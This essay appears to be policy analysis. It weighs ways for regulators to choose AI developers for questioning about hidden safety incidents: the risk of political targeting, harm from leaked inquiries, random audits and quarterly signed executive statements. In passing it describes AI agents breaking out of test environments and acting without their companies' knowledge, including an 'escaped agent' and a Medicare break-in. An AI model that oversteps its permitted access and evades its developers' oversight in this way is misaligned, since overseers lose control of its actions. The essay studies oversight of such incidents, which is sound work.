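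Politically motivated selection is the hardest of these problems, because the low legal threshold that allows early questions also makes it easy to harass a disfavoured company. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, and describes the task force as aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation. State attorneys general and congressional committees also have political interests. An official with a dozen weak signals to choose from could find one at almost any developer.

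Courts offer some protection. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. But few companies could prove retaliation. A better safeguard is to write down in advance which signals count and how much, keep a dated record of every estimate, and let an inspector general or a court compare the companies the agency questioned with those it did not. This would expose crude favouritism, but it would not catch a regulator that had chosen its criteria to target a particular company.

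False alarms could also cost shareholders money, because investors may mistake a question for an accusation. At an 18 per cent estimate, 82 per cent of letters would go to companies with no serious hidden incident. Anthropic's shares have been on the market since November. Punto Informatico described the Commission's requests as an investigation, whereas Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) described them as a step before any formal investigation.

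The decision rule can include this harm. Suppose a letter has a 10 per cent chance of leaking and a leak does 10 units of harm. The letter's expected harm rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold for sending it rises from 12.5 to 25 per cent, so a delay is no longer enough to justify it. Keeping letters confidential would reduce the expected harm, and the SEC normally keeps its investigations private. AI regulators have been less discreet. Bonta announced his subpoena in a press release, and the press reported the FTC's demands almost at once. Sending the same letter to every developer would help more than confidentiality, because investors could infer nothing about a developer from its having received one.

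### Random audits

A regulator that chose developers at random would avoid most of these problems. Companies could not trigger an audit by being cautious or avoid one by managing their signals, and officials could not pick a target. Random audits would also show how common undisclosed incidents are. The Internal Revenue Service audited roughly 45,000 randomly chosen individual returns for the 2001 tax year, partly to measure unpaid tax and partly to improve its formula for choosing whom to audit.

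The small number of frontier developers makes this much harder to copy. A regulator would need about 138 audits to measure a base rate of 10 per cent to within five percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would take about 35 years at one audit a quarter. A random inspection would also lose money on the invented values, because at a 10 per cent base rate it would cost 5 and return 0.8 on average.

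Deterrence is a better argument for random audits, and it is stronger when there are few developers. If a regulator inspected one of five developers, chosen at random, each quarter, a company that hid an incident for a year would have a 59 per cent chance of being inspected in that time. But audits deter companies only if inspectors would find the incident. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find three break-ins, and an inspector who examined 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. Even a randomly timed inspection would therefore have to concentrate on security alerts and the riskiest tests, which means using signals from inside the company.

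### Signed statements

A regulator could instead require a named executive at every developer to sign a statement each quarter that the company knows of no serious incident it has not reported. American law has similarly required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports since 2002, and an executive who wilfully signs a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

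A developer that signed such a statement while hiding an incident would be telling a lie that someone could prove, rather than just staying silent. When Anthropic postponed pretraining, Amodei denied only that an incident had caused the delay. A statement that Anthropic had no unreported serious incident would have ruled out much more, and he would have had a personal reason to check before signing it. Such a statement would also help employees who knew of an escaped agent. They could report to the government that the statement was false, which is easier than arguing that the danger met a legal threshold for catastrophe.

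Statements require little work from the regulator because the company does most of it. Suppose a statement's burden on the regulator is 0.2 on the earlier scale and it reveals a third of hidden incidents. At a base rate of 10 per cent, its expected benefit would be about 0.27, so it would be worth requiring from every developer, even those showing no signal. At a base rate of 1 per cent, this would be worthwhile only if it also discouraged companies from hiding incidents.

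An executive can certify only what the company knows. OpenAI could truthfully have signed such a statement at the end of June, when nobody there is known to have found the Medicare break-in. Virkkunen told ECO that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A duty that covers only what a company knows also gives it a reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, a company has reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. The statement should therefore describe how the company searched, including which runs it monitored and which it did not.

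The regulator could also check later signals against the statement. If a developer certified that it had no incidents in a quarter and then abruptly disabled web access in several products, the regulator could ask which events led to the change and whether the company knew of them when it signed.

No American authority yet requires anything like this. In October, the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents and called this a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalties or means of monitoring compliance. The task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and has until about the start of February 2027 to make its recommendations.
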